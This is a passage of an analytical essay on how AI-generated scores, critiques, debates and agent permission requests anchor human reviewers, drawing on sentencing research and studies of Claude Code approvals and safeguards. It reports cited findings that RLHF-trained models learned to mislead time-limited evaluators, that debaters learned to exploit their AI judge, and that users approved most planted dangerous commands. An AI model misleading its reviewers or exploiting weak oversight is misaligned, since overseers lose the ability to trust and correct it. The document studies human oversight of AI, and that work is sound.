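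Access to other evidence probably matters too. The hotline workers could check a family's history themselves, and they resisted scores that were too low. But access alone isn't enough, because the radiologists could see the whole image and many still accepted the wrong rating.

Concern about blame can lead judges to follow a recommendation to release or one to detain. Kentucky's recommendation made judges less exposed to blame for releasing people, and they released more. An approaching election made it risky for judges to reject a recommendation to detain. In both cases, the recommendation influenced judges most when following it protected them.

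Judges' deference may also fade. Judges in Virginia appeared to use the scores less over time, and the effect in Texas lasted less than two months. A one-afternoon experiment can't detect such a decline, so it may overstate a tool's influence after a year of daily use.

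## What does the evidence predict for people who approve AI outputs?

A risk score gives a judge information about a defendant, but many people now have to judge the work of AI systems, often with a second AI system's opinion on the screen. The research on courts suggests five predictions about how these reviewers will behave. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have published results that bear on all five, though some only loosely.

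### Three kinds of review

Scoring an AI system's answers while seeing an AI grader's score is the review task most like sentencing. An insurance reviewer who sees an 8 out of 10 has an anchor on the same scale as her own answer, and her score can move partly or all the way toward it. In a common variant, the AI system suggests labels instead of scores, such as whether a quotation expresses mistrust of vaccines, and the reviewer keeps or changes them.

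Other reviewers use an AI *critic* that points out faults in the work they are judging. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described early critics at OpenAI that found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead the reader. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The anchor here is the critic's verdict that something is wrong, which comes with a selection of facts, much like a presentence report. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person chooses between them. This resembles a hearing with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, but usually neither side proposes a number.

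The third kind of review involves an AI *agent*, a system that carries out tasks by acting on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users to approve its commands and file changes. The proposed action is the recommendation, and the user answers yes or no.

A judge can respond to a demand for 36 months with a sentence of 24, but a user can only approve or reject a command. The influence of a verdict therefore shows up only across many decisions, as a rise in the share that match it. Approval can also have causes with no counterpart in numerical anchoring. One is that rejecting a command interrupts the work. Another is automation bias or plain inattention, when a user approves a command she hasn't read and so has no opinion of her own for an anchor to shift.

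### From a shifted score to a wrong approval

Many systems turn a score into a verdict by approving everything above a cutoff. Suppose an output deserves 5 out of 10, the AI grader gives it 8, and approval needs at least 6. A reviewer who would have given it 5 on her own now gives it:

reviewer's score = 5 + pass-through × (8 − 5)

The last column of the table is for reviewers whose own scores would follow a bell curve around 5, with a standard deviation of 1, instead of all being exactly 5.

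| Pass-through | Reviewer's score | Decision | Share who approve if reviewers vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | Reject | 16% |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | Reject | 31% |
| 0.4 | 6.2 | Approve | 63% |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | Approve | Nearly 100% |

The three positive values resemble the pass-through of Maryland's worksheet errors in drug and violent cases, but they are not estimates for people who review AI outputs.

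If reviewers are identical, none wrongly approves the output until pass-through reaches one-third, at which point they all do. If reviewers vary, a pass-through of 0.2 already doubles the share of wrong approvals, because some reviewers' scores were already close to the approval threshold of 6. The pass-through needed for approval also depends on the output's quality. An output that deserves 5.8 needs only about 0.1, while one that deserves 2 needs about 0.7.

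Suppose a reviewer would give an output a 5 on her own, but she first sees that the grader gave it an 8. At a pass-through of 0.4, her score moves 40% of the way toward the grader's, to 6.2. Her score looks independent of the grader's, but she has approved an output she would otherwise have rejected.

### Part of a wrong score should reach the reviewer's score

The closest test is *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. In the harsh version, a list showed that four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had.

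In the harsh version, the teachers' marks missed the fair one by an average of 1.4 points when they were told the 5 came from a colleague, and by 1.6 points when they were told it came from an AI system. If teachers would otherwise have averaged 8, pass-through was at most 0.46 for the colleague's mark and 0.53 for the AI system's. The true figures could be lower because the measure counts every miss, including marks above 8. Strict teachers might also have given a 7 without seeing a suggested mark, and the study had no comparison group that graded without one.

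The difference between the two labels is better supported, because the researchers assigned them at random. It also compares responses to the same number when attributed to a person and to a machine, which the studies of risk scores and radiologists did not do. Teachers deferred more to the machine than to the person when the recommendation was too harsh, and about equally to both when it was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the extra deference to teachers' beliefs about the AI system's ability and responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers on average rated the AI source less favourably than the human one in both versions.

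Experiments on numerical advice give weights of a similar size. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and revised their forecast. They gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI system, 0.55 to a personal AI assistant and 0.55 to a human expert. The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so this study shows no clear preference for machines or people. Another standard measure gave lower weights of 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert.

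The pathologists' weights of 0.41 and 0.48 on their AI system's estimates fall in the same range. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move about 30 percent of the way toward advice, though general practitioners estimating cancer risk with an AI system moved 54 percent. Only the teachers' 5 was wrong every time, and most of these figures come from advice that was often right, so part of the movement was sensible.

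When the AI system gives a verdict instead of a number, the best evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had online workers check sentences written by an AI model. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for a typical worker. The study then focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure and was right only 60.5 percent of the time. When the fact-checker was right, seeing its verdict and reasoning raised workers' accuracy from 71 to 86 percent. When it was wrong, workers who saw both did significantly worse than those without help. Seeing only the verdict did not reliably reduce accuracy, so much of the influence may have come from the reasoning.

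*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by agents and deceptive answers. Three workers judged each item, and the study used their most common answer. In one condition, workers first saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale.

| | No help | Claude's candidate answers shown |
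|---|---|---|
| Correct, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct, items Claude got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Correct, items Claude got right | | 7.3 points higher than without help |

Overall accuracy barely changed because Claude was right about nearly two-thirds of the items, and the workers' 7.3-point gain on those almost made up for their 16.1-point loss on the rest. The loss matters more for oversight, since a human check is supposed to catch what the AI system misses. On detailed unsafe plans, the workers' accuracy fell from 89.7 to 81.2 percent with Claude's help.

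The comparison cannot establish cause and effect because of how Shi and colleagues assigned workers to the conditions. They also sorted the items by Claude's separate answers to the same questions, which sometimes differed from the advice workers saw. Both results still agree with the randomised experiments, and the first prediction is the best supported of the five.

### The pull should grow when the work is unfamiliar or complex

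Maryland judges seemed to ignore worksheet errors for property crimes, which they may have known well, and very experienced radiologists resisted false alarms better than beginners. Experience should also help people who approve AI outputs. For example, someone who has handled insurance claims for years should be able to reject more of the wrong scores that a newcomer would find plausible.

The pathologists fit this prediction. Rosbach and colleagues found that those with more years in the field depended less on the AI, as did those who had felt surer of their unaided estimates. But the researchers could not assign experience at random, and only 28 people took part. After the AI estimate appeared, confidence was a poor guide to independence from the AI, because the experts who then felt surest tended to rely on it more.

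Practice did not protect the fact-checkers in the same way. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of workers later, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. But on sentences where the AI fact-checker's confidence was low, seeing its reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced the workers' accuracy, whereas the same help had made no significant difference overall in the earlier round.

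One explanation is that, under the formula for the best weight, reviewers should give advice less weight as their own judgment improves. If practice halves the weight a reviewer should give the advice but reduces the weight she does give it by only a quarter, the pull is weaker, but the error from following the advice too closely can still be larger. So the prediction about the pull could be right even though a wrong recommendation can reduce experienced reviewers' accuracy more.

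At the other extreme, people who know almost nothing about a question are rarely right on their own, so a wrong recommendation can do little to lower their accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested workers on 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had little confidence. Unaided workers got 28.4 percent right. Those who saw the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, got 38.3 percent right, about the same as the model alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and did not fall where it was wrong. The workers may have relied heavily on the model, but on questions this hard, they would mostly have been wrong without it in the cases where it was wrong.

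The effect of task complexity is hard to separate from the effect of advice quality. In Shi and colleagues' study, when the candidate answers came from Claude, accuracy fell by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions and rose by more than 30 points on a set about bias and fairness. The AI assistant could not search the web for the factual questions. The difference probably reflects the kind of help more than the difficulty of the questions. A proper test of complexity would give reviewers the same wrong score on simple and complex versions of one task.

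Another concern is that a generative model's fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than its output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this possibility but found no study that had tested it directly. If it is true, the effect should be greatest on unfamiliar work, where a reviewer has little to go on besides the explanation.

### High agreement should be weak evidence of careful review

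Researchers can hide a recommendation from some reviewers, as in the Wisconsin bail trial, to find out how much of reviewers' agreement with it comes from seeing it.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. The workers chose the labels that applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers did this alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

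| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy score, with the people's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The accuracy score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1, and the 0.79 comes from workers who saw the suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the model had not improved. The workers checking its labels had moved toward them, and the workers' answers were then used to grade the model. A company that evaluated its model this way would see strong agreement among reviewers and a high score, both partly caused by the suggestions.

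The labels were subjective, and GPT-4 might have drawn attention to themes that readers had overlooked, so some of the changes may have been improvements. But the suggestions also changed what the workers found. Without suggestions, they identified only 4 excerpts in which someone described basing decisions on data, compared with 19 with suggestions. Failures on simple comprehension questions did not rise significantly, so a basic attention check would not have exposed the problem.

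Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most detailed figures for agents. Users approved 97 percent of the permission requests in Claude Code. This figure alone is nearly useless for measuring how carefully they reviewed the requests. If 10 of every 1,000 requested commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of the requests, only one percentage point less than someone who approves them all without reading.

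Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it inserted a permission request showing a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its own product. The testers were also not working on code they cared about, so ordinary developers may be more careful. The comparison with auto mode is incomplete without the rate of false alarms, since a check that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. But even if developers refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

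Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposed, and takes this as a sign that they scrutinize larger decisions more closely. That seems likely, though users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. Approvals of single commands are even harder to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

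Sometimes even a careful user could not have reviewed an agent's action properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request lacked the information users needed because it showed a command but not what the command would do to their files. These users were like a judge given a recommended sentence but no report. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script permits whatever code the script contains.

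Few teams could find such mistakes afterwards. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that only 20 percent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The others would have at most an approval rate, with no record to check it against.

### Opposing recommendations should offset each other only in part

In the experiment with German law students, longer prosecution requests led to longer sentences even when the defence had also named a figure. A second AI score should likewise reduce the influence of a wrong score without removing it.

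Participants in the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* gave the company's AI system a weight of 0.37 and the personal assistant 0.28 when they saw recommendations from both. That left roughly 0.35 for their own initial forecast, the same as when they saw only the company's system, so adding the assistant's recommendation reduced their reliance on the company's system but not on their own forecast.

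Suppose a reviewer used these weights for the output that deserves a 5. One AI grader gives it 8 and another gives it 4:

reviewer's score = 0.35 × 5 + 0.37 × 8 + 0.28 × 4 = 5.8

If she had seen only the 8 and weighted it at 0.65, her score would have been about 7. Seeing the second score as well brings hers below the cutoff of 6, but it is still 0.8 points too high. It would be right only if the two graders' errors happened to cancel out. This assumes that people keep the same weights when the two systems disagree strongly. They may not, since some of the law students seemed to follow one side or the other when the demands were far apart.

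Debates about yes-or-no questions differ because people cannot settle on a midpoint. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Some participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, while others questioned a single copy that defended one of the two.

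Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. After a session with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The single advisers defended the false statement as often as the true one, so people who always believed them would have been right half the time.

The debate result is encouraging but modest. Guessing would have produced 50 percent accuracy, and more than four in ten people still chose the false statement. The debate group also began with lower accuracy, so its improvement overstates its advantage over the other group. The groups' final scores differ by nine points, a gap that chance could produce with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other.

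*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study, found a clearer advantage for debate. People with either mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI system, and fewer of them switched from a true answer to a false one.

Jain and colleagues showed workers two opposed cases, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and one that it was not, and found neither benefit nor harm. When workers saw a single case with a verdict, they adopted the AI system's errors but also gained from its correct answers. With two opposed cases, they did neither. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored both cases. If so, the two recommendations offset each other completely, which is more than the prediction allows, but they gave the reviewer no useful help.

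Listing alternatives was not enough to produce independent judgment. In Shi and colleagues' study, when Claude's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on the screen was right, workers who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on a test of detecting lies and 16 percent on a test about emotional conversations. Picking at random among three answers would have done better. The screen showed the answers in random order without marking Claude's favourite, so workers were not deferring to a ranking. Either the rationale for the wrong answer was more persuasive, or people and the model found the same mistake plausible.

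The evidence supports the prediction for numerical scores, but only through a calculation based on a different task. In debates, opposing recommendations can do more than cancel each other out, because each side may supply facts the other omitted. Anchoring research provides little evidence about how often that happens.

### Shorter reviews should produce more approvals

Shorter reviews should lead to more approvals when approving is the easy option, as it is for a user who wants an agent to finish its task and can approve with one keystroke. An insurance reviewer with no AI score on the screen has no such default, so in a hurry she might reject good answers as often as she approves bad ones.

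If hurried reviewers approve more outputs, they may be checking less, relying more on the AI system's opinion, or both. Suppose unhurried reviewers approve 20 percent of bad outputs when they see no AI score and 35 percent when they see a score of 8, while hurried reviewers approve 40 and 55 percent. Hurrying adds 20 percentage points, but seeing the score adds 15 in both cases, so the score's influence has not grown. If the hurried reviewers who saw the 8 had approved 70 percent instead, its influence would have doubled. Even then, some of the increase might be sensible, as with the pathologists.

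The results for planted commands fit the explanation based on checking. Testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. The screen showed no score, and a habit of approving is enough to explain the fall. The testers could probably have recognised many of the commands if they had looked. When Shi and colleagues asked online workers directly whether detailed agent plans were safe, groups of three recognised nearly 90 percent of the unsafe ones without help. The people and dangers were different, and a group vote is more reliable than one person's answer, but the gap is very large.

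The fall from 17 to 5 percent may still overstate the effect of repetition. Testers who approve everything quickly could reach their fiftieth request sooner than careful ones, so the later group may have contained more people who were careless from the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes that developers review less closely as requests accumulate, but leaves this for others to test.

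Repetition is also different from a time limit. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) asserts that people under time pressure tend to believe the AI system instead of overseeing it. That may be true of approvals, but the pathologists did not overturn their correct judgments in response to wrong AI figures more often when they faced a countdown.

More time does not guarantee more checking. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those who didn't, and still adopted most of the suggestions. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for the added time. Shi and colleagues also found that substantially longer reviews were not consistently more accurate. A company that doubles the time for each review could therefore see little change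 in its approvals if reviewers spend the extra time reading the AI system's explanation.

### Where courts are a poor guide

A reviewer can check some AI outputs by running code, opening a cited source or comparing an insurance answer with the policy, whereas a judge cannot look up the right sentence for a burglary. This should narrow the range of scores the reviewer finds plausible and leave less room for an anchor, but only if she does the checking. The Greek teachers had a list that marked every answer right or wrong and needed only to count, yet their scores missed the fair mark by about a point and a half in the harsh version. Many other outputs, such as advice on a difficult decision, are no easier to verify than a criminal sentence.

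Companies can also test reviewers with cases whose answers are known. Courts can't test judges with made-up defendants, so the Maryland researchers had to rely on clerks' errors. In experiments, Anthropic could plant a dangerous command in every session, and Goulas and colleagues could choose exactly how wrong the displayed mark would be. An AI company could randomly vary the displayed score in a small share of its ordinary reviews and measure pass-through directly. Such tests are less informative when nobody can establish the right answer, or when the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

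The AI system may also be better at the task than the person checking its output, whereas a judge and a probation officer work from much the same file and neither has an obvious advantage. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was more accurate than the workers overall, so following it closely was often reasonable. In such cases, a human check is useful when people catch errors that the AI system misses. On 12.7 percent of all items in Shi and colleagues' study, unaided groups were right and Claude was wrong. In Anthropic's test, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so adding their judgment to auto mode would have improved it very little.

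People who approve AI outputs also make far more decisions than judges, whose sentences each have a hearing and a written record. Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. If a developer sees 200 requests a day, one in 1,000 of them is dangerous, and she catches 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, she approves a dangerous command about once every six working days.

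Many users have responded by no longer approving each action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it approve all of its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several paid plans. In Claude Code, users of auto mode go back to approving actions themselves mainly after the automated check has blocked several. The requests they then see will be riskier on average than the routine ones that formed their habits.

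Prosecutors' demands differ from case to case, but one AI grader may score every output that a company reviews, so it can also spread the same error widely. If it overrates confident answers, its scores will pull all the reviewers in the same direction, and they will agree with each other more. A guideline table that is too harsh for everyone would affect judges in the same way.

The most important difference is that an AI model can learn from the reviewers' decisions. Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those people rated highly. If reviewers approve wrong answers that look right, this training rewards the model for producing more of them. A probation officer may also learn what a judge will accept, but not through an automatic process that uses thousands of approvals.

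In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a language model of the time before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Evaluators' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 percent on programming problems. Because everyone worked under a time limit, the experiment does not show how much the limit contributed. It does show that a change in a model's outputs can raise a reviewer's error rate without any change in the reviewer.

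Debate may also have this problem. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that trained models through debate. In one, by Wells and co-authors, the debaters learned to exploit the weaknesses of the AI model judging them. In the other, by Kenton and co-authors, models trained through debate gamed the reward less than models trained with a standard method that uses AI feedback. Trial lawyers also study the judge, but they can't practise on the same judge thousands of times.

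Companies may also use reviewers' scores to retrain the AI grader that influenced those scores. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* warns that errors then compound. If anchoring is the only problem, simple arithmetic suggests that the error lasts several rounds but shrinks each time. If a grader overrates some type of answer by 3 points and pass-through is 0.4, the reviewers overrate it by 1.2 points. A new grader that learns perfectly from their scores is off by 1.2 points, and the one after that by about 0.5. The error would grow only if something else added to it, for example if the model under review learned to exploit the grader's weakness, or if reviewers gradually adopted the grader's standards and came to believe that work they once scored 5 deserved a 6.

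## Which safeguards reduce the pull of a recommendation?

Courts and AI companies can try to weaken a recommendation's influence by changing when people see it or what they must do before accepting it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found smaller anchoring effects, or none, in studies that used a debiasing method. That result combines many methods, so it doesn't show which would help a judge or reviewer.

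### Recording one's own judgment first

Having reviewers record a score before they see the recommendation keeps it from influencing their initial judgment. A reviewer who writes down a 5 before seeing an AI grader's 8 can still move toward the 8, but the record will show how far she moved. Public agencies often use the opposite order. In Catalonia, officials who use RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, see its assessment first and then click to confirm or change it, so they never record an independent judgment.

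Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) imitated this procedure in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first of two experiments, 150 Spanish participants read witness statements that all pointed toward a defendant's guilt or all toward innocence. They judged each defendant either before or after seeing an AI system's assessment, which matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when people saw the assessment before judging.

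Recording a provisional judgment first also reduced the pull of recommendations on professionals in one study. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's flags together with the image, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags. A flag appeared whenever the system's confidence reached 60 percent, so the researchers could compare findings just above and below that threshold. A flag raised the chance that radiologists reported a finding by 24 percentage points when they saw it from the start, and by 11 points when they recorded a diagnosis first. For findings critical to the animal's health, the order made almost no difference.

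The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5 percent of those on which they disagreed with the AI system. Writing down an answer first may therefore anchor reviewers to their own judgment instead. The extra step did not measurably slow the radiologists down (they averaged 191 seconds per image with it and 189 without), but speeds varied so much between radiologists that the study could have missed a real delay.

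A more recent trial found that seeing the AI system's opinion first can be better. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85 percent, and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But the doctors who saw the AI opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 87 percent and doctors without it scored 75 percent, so doctors had little to gain from resisting its advice in these cases. Answering first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, but this difference was significant only when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the procedure (723 seconds against 631).

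In the same trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently. Its analysis still seemed to depend on what the doctors had written. A company that wants two independent opinions also has to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI system.

### Moving the guideline range

Bennett, the federal judge who blames anchoring for the small change in sentences after *Booker*, also wants judges to choose a range before seeing the recommended one. Federal presentence reports usually give the guideline calculation near the beginning. Under his proposal, the judge would read about the defendant's history and the other factors the law requires her to consider, write down a tentative sentencing range, and only then look at the guideline range. She would also see figures such as the average sentence for the offence in her district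 and nationally, how often judges depart from the guidelines, and how often similar offenders commit new crimes.

The Supreme Court said in *Gall* that judges should begin a sentencing by calculating the guideline range. Bennett reads this as a rule for the hearing that leaves judges free to prepare in a different order. Any federal judge could therefore ask the probation office to rearrange its reports without waiting for Congress or the Supreme Court.

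Bennett bases the proposal on earlier anchoring research and did not test it himself. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) offers some indirect support from a preregistered experiment on ordinary estimates. Participants saw an anchor before or after reading background information. Their estimates moved 51 percent of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68 percent when it came later. The paper reports an effect size (*d*) of 0.52, although its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8.

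That experiment changed only the order of the information. Bennett considers the tentative range the key to his proposal, because a judge who has written one down must ask herself why it differs from the guideline range. Reordering alone may help an experienced judge less, because she can often guess the guideline range from the charge and the defendant's record before she reaches the calculation.

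### Listing reasons against the number

A reviewer who has to argue against a recommended number must look for facts that don't fit it. This safeguard should work especially well if anchors mainly affect which facts come to mind, but that explanation of anchoring has failed several tests.

The British government tried a related method on probation staff, who recommend sentences to courts. *An evaluation of a brief intervention to protect good decision-making* (Barnett and Fitzalan Howard, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 108 staff who write reports for 14 courts in England and Wales. About half had to name a feasible alternative to the sentence they first thought of, make the best case for it, and then choose between the two. Any anchor would have been the writer's own first idea. The task was meant to make proposals fairer to people from ethnic minorities. The trial measured whether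 each proposal was mainly rehabilitative or mainly punitive and how heavy a burden it placed on the offender, so it can't show whether the task reduces the pull of a number.

The task made no detectable difference to the burden, and it seems to have made the proposals less fair. Staff without the task proposed mainly rehabilitative sentences for 47 percent of people from ethnic minorities and 55 percent of white people. Staff with the task proposed them for 37 and 58 percent. The gap was widest in reports whose writers had not done the task properly, and there was no significant effect when the analysis was limited to properly completed tasks. Barnett and Fitzalan Howard suggest that some staff resented the task and reacted against it. Some staff wrote dozens of the 985 reports, so a few people's habits could also account for part of the difference.

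Staff completed the task properly for only 58.5 percent of the reports that required it, and a quarter of the staff never completed it properly. The task took an average of 7.4 minutes. Eight of the 11 people interviewed said they already had too little time for reports due the same day. Eight also thought their experience made the task unnecessary, although six said it might help others.

### Explaining the final number

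Judges could explain the number they choose. People who expect to defend a decision may think harder about it, and laboratory research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that this expectation reduces anchoring.

In 2009, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether expecting review and having to explain an award would weaken the anchor. All 82 administrative law judges in the test heard about an award on a television court show, but only some heard the amount, $415,300. The researchers told some judges that a review of their decision was very likely and asked them to explain their award. They told the others that a review was extremely unlikely and asked for no explanation. Hearing the amount raised the median award about sevenfold in both groups, from $5,000 to $37,500 among judges asked to explain and from $7,500 to $50,000 among the rest.

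Each of the four groups had only about 20 judges, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, explanations might not help, because a judge can choose the number first and then find reasons for it. Requiring an explanation only from people who reject a recommendation, as Virginia does with its judges, probably makes the recommendation more influential.

### Warnings

A warning about anchoring leaves people to correct their own bias. According to research Bennett cites, they can do this only if they know they are biased, want to correct the bias, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answers to adjust them. A general warning makes people aware of the bias and perhaps motivates them to correct it, but it doesn't meet the other two conditions.

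Merely warning people about anchors does little, according to Rachlinski and colleagues. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues also found no evidence in their replications that forewarning changed the strength of anchoring. A warning might work better if it gave the direction of the error, which helped students in research by Simmons and colleagues when they could win a prize. For example, knowing that local prosecutors usually ask for six months too much is more useful to a judge than a general explanation of anchoring.

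Warnings about AI systems may be more useful. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of tissue samples, most groups with help from an AI system, and then classified more without it. Some participants read a message emphasising that the system could be wrong, which reduced how much they picked up its biases. The warning takes only seconds to read, but its effect may wear off if people see it above every output.

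### More numbers

A second recommendation can partly offset a wrong one, as it did for the German law students who heard from both the prosecution and the defence. Data on comparable cases might help more, because if an anchor distorts a judge's sense of what counts as a large award, seeing several real awards could correct that sense.

In Study 4 of their 2015 article, Rachlinski and colleagues tested whether information about other awards reduces the pull of an anchor. They asked 242 judges in Ohio how much to award a 31-year-old teacher who had lost his right arm when a delivery truck hit his car. In some versions, the teacher mentioned that someone like him had won money on a television court show, either $150,000 or $10 million depending on the version. Half of the judges also read about a newspaper article that listed three awards upheld on appeal: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1,050,000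 for an amputated leg and severe back pain, and $11 million for paralysis with brain damage.

| Median award | $150,000 mentioned | No figure mentioned | $10 million mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the article | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| With the article | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The article halved the gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor medians, from $500,000 to $250,000. But the low figure still reduced the median by $250,000, as it had without the article. The apparent protection against the high figure is also uncertain, because a second analysis using the square roots of the awards found no reliable effect of the high figure to begin with.

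The article also tended to raise awards, perhaps because the $11 million case acted as a high anchor. Whoever chooses the comparable cases can therefore influence the result. Bennett's proposal to show judges average sentences has a related weakness, since earlier judges chose those sentences after seeing the guideline range. If the range anchored those judges, the averages will carry some of its influence into the next case.

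### Evidence without a verdict

Another safeguard is to show reviewers the evidence but not the conclusion. A court can remove the recommended sentence from a presentence report, as researchers did for some of the English magistrates in 1978. A company can show reviewers the policy clause relevant to an insurance answer without the AI grader's score. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded that showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust than also showing the AI fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence.

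The evidence helps more when it is easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI advice only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task unaided. A quoted clause with a link to its page meets that condition, but three paragraphs of argument may not. The reviewer also still depends on whoever selected the evidence, much as a judge depends on the probation officer's choice of facts.

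### The cost of rejecting good advice

A safeguard that makes people reject more wrong recommendations may also make them reject more correct ones. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) shows how the two effects can cancel out. The study analysed answers from 199 online participants who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

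The table shows what would happen to 100 suggestions about which ingredient to remove. The counts are approximate, and those for right suggestions are the overall results minus the results for wrong suggestions.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that prompt thought |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion, accepted | 54 | 50 |
| Right suggestion, rejected | 21 | 25 |
| Wrong suggestion, accepted | 16 | 12 |
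| Wrong suggestion, rejected for the right answer | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong suggestion, rejected for another wrong answer | 7 | 6 |

With the designs that prompted thought, participants got about five more answers right where the system was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. They got 57 answers right in total instead of 56, and the researchers found no significant difference in overall performance. The designs also did not fully restore independent judgment. When the system was wrong, people without AI help chose the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people prompted to think and 8 percent for those who saw the suggestion at once.

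The balance depends on how often the recommendation is wrong:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × gain when wrong) − (share right × loss when right)

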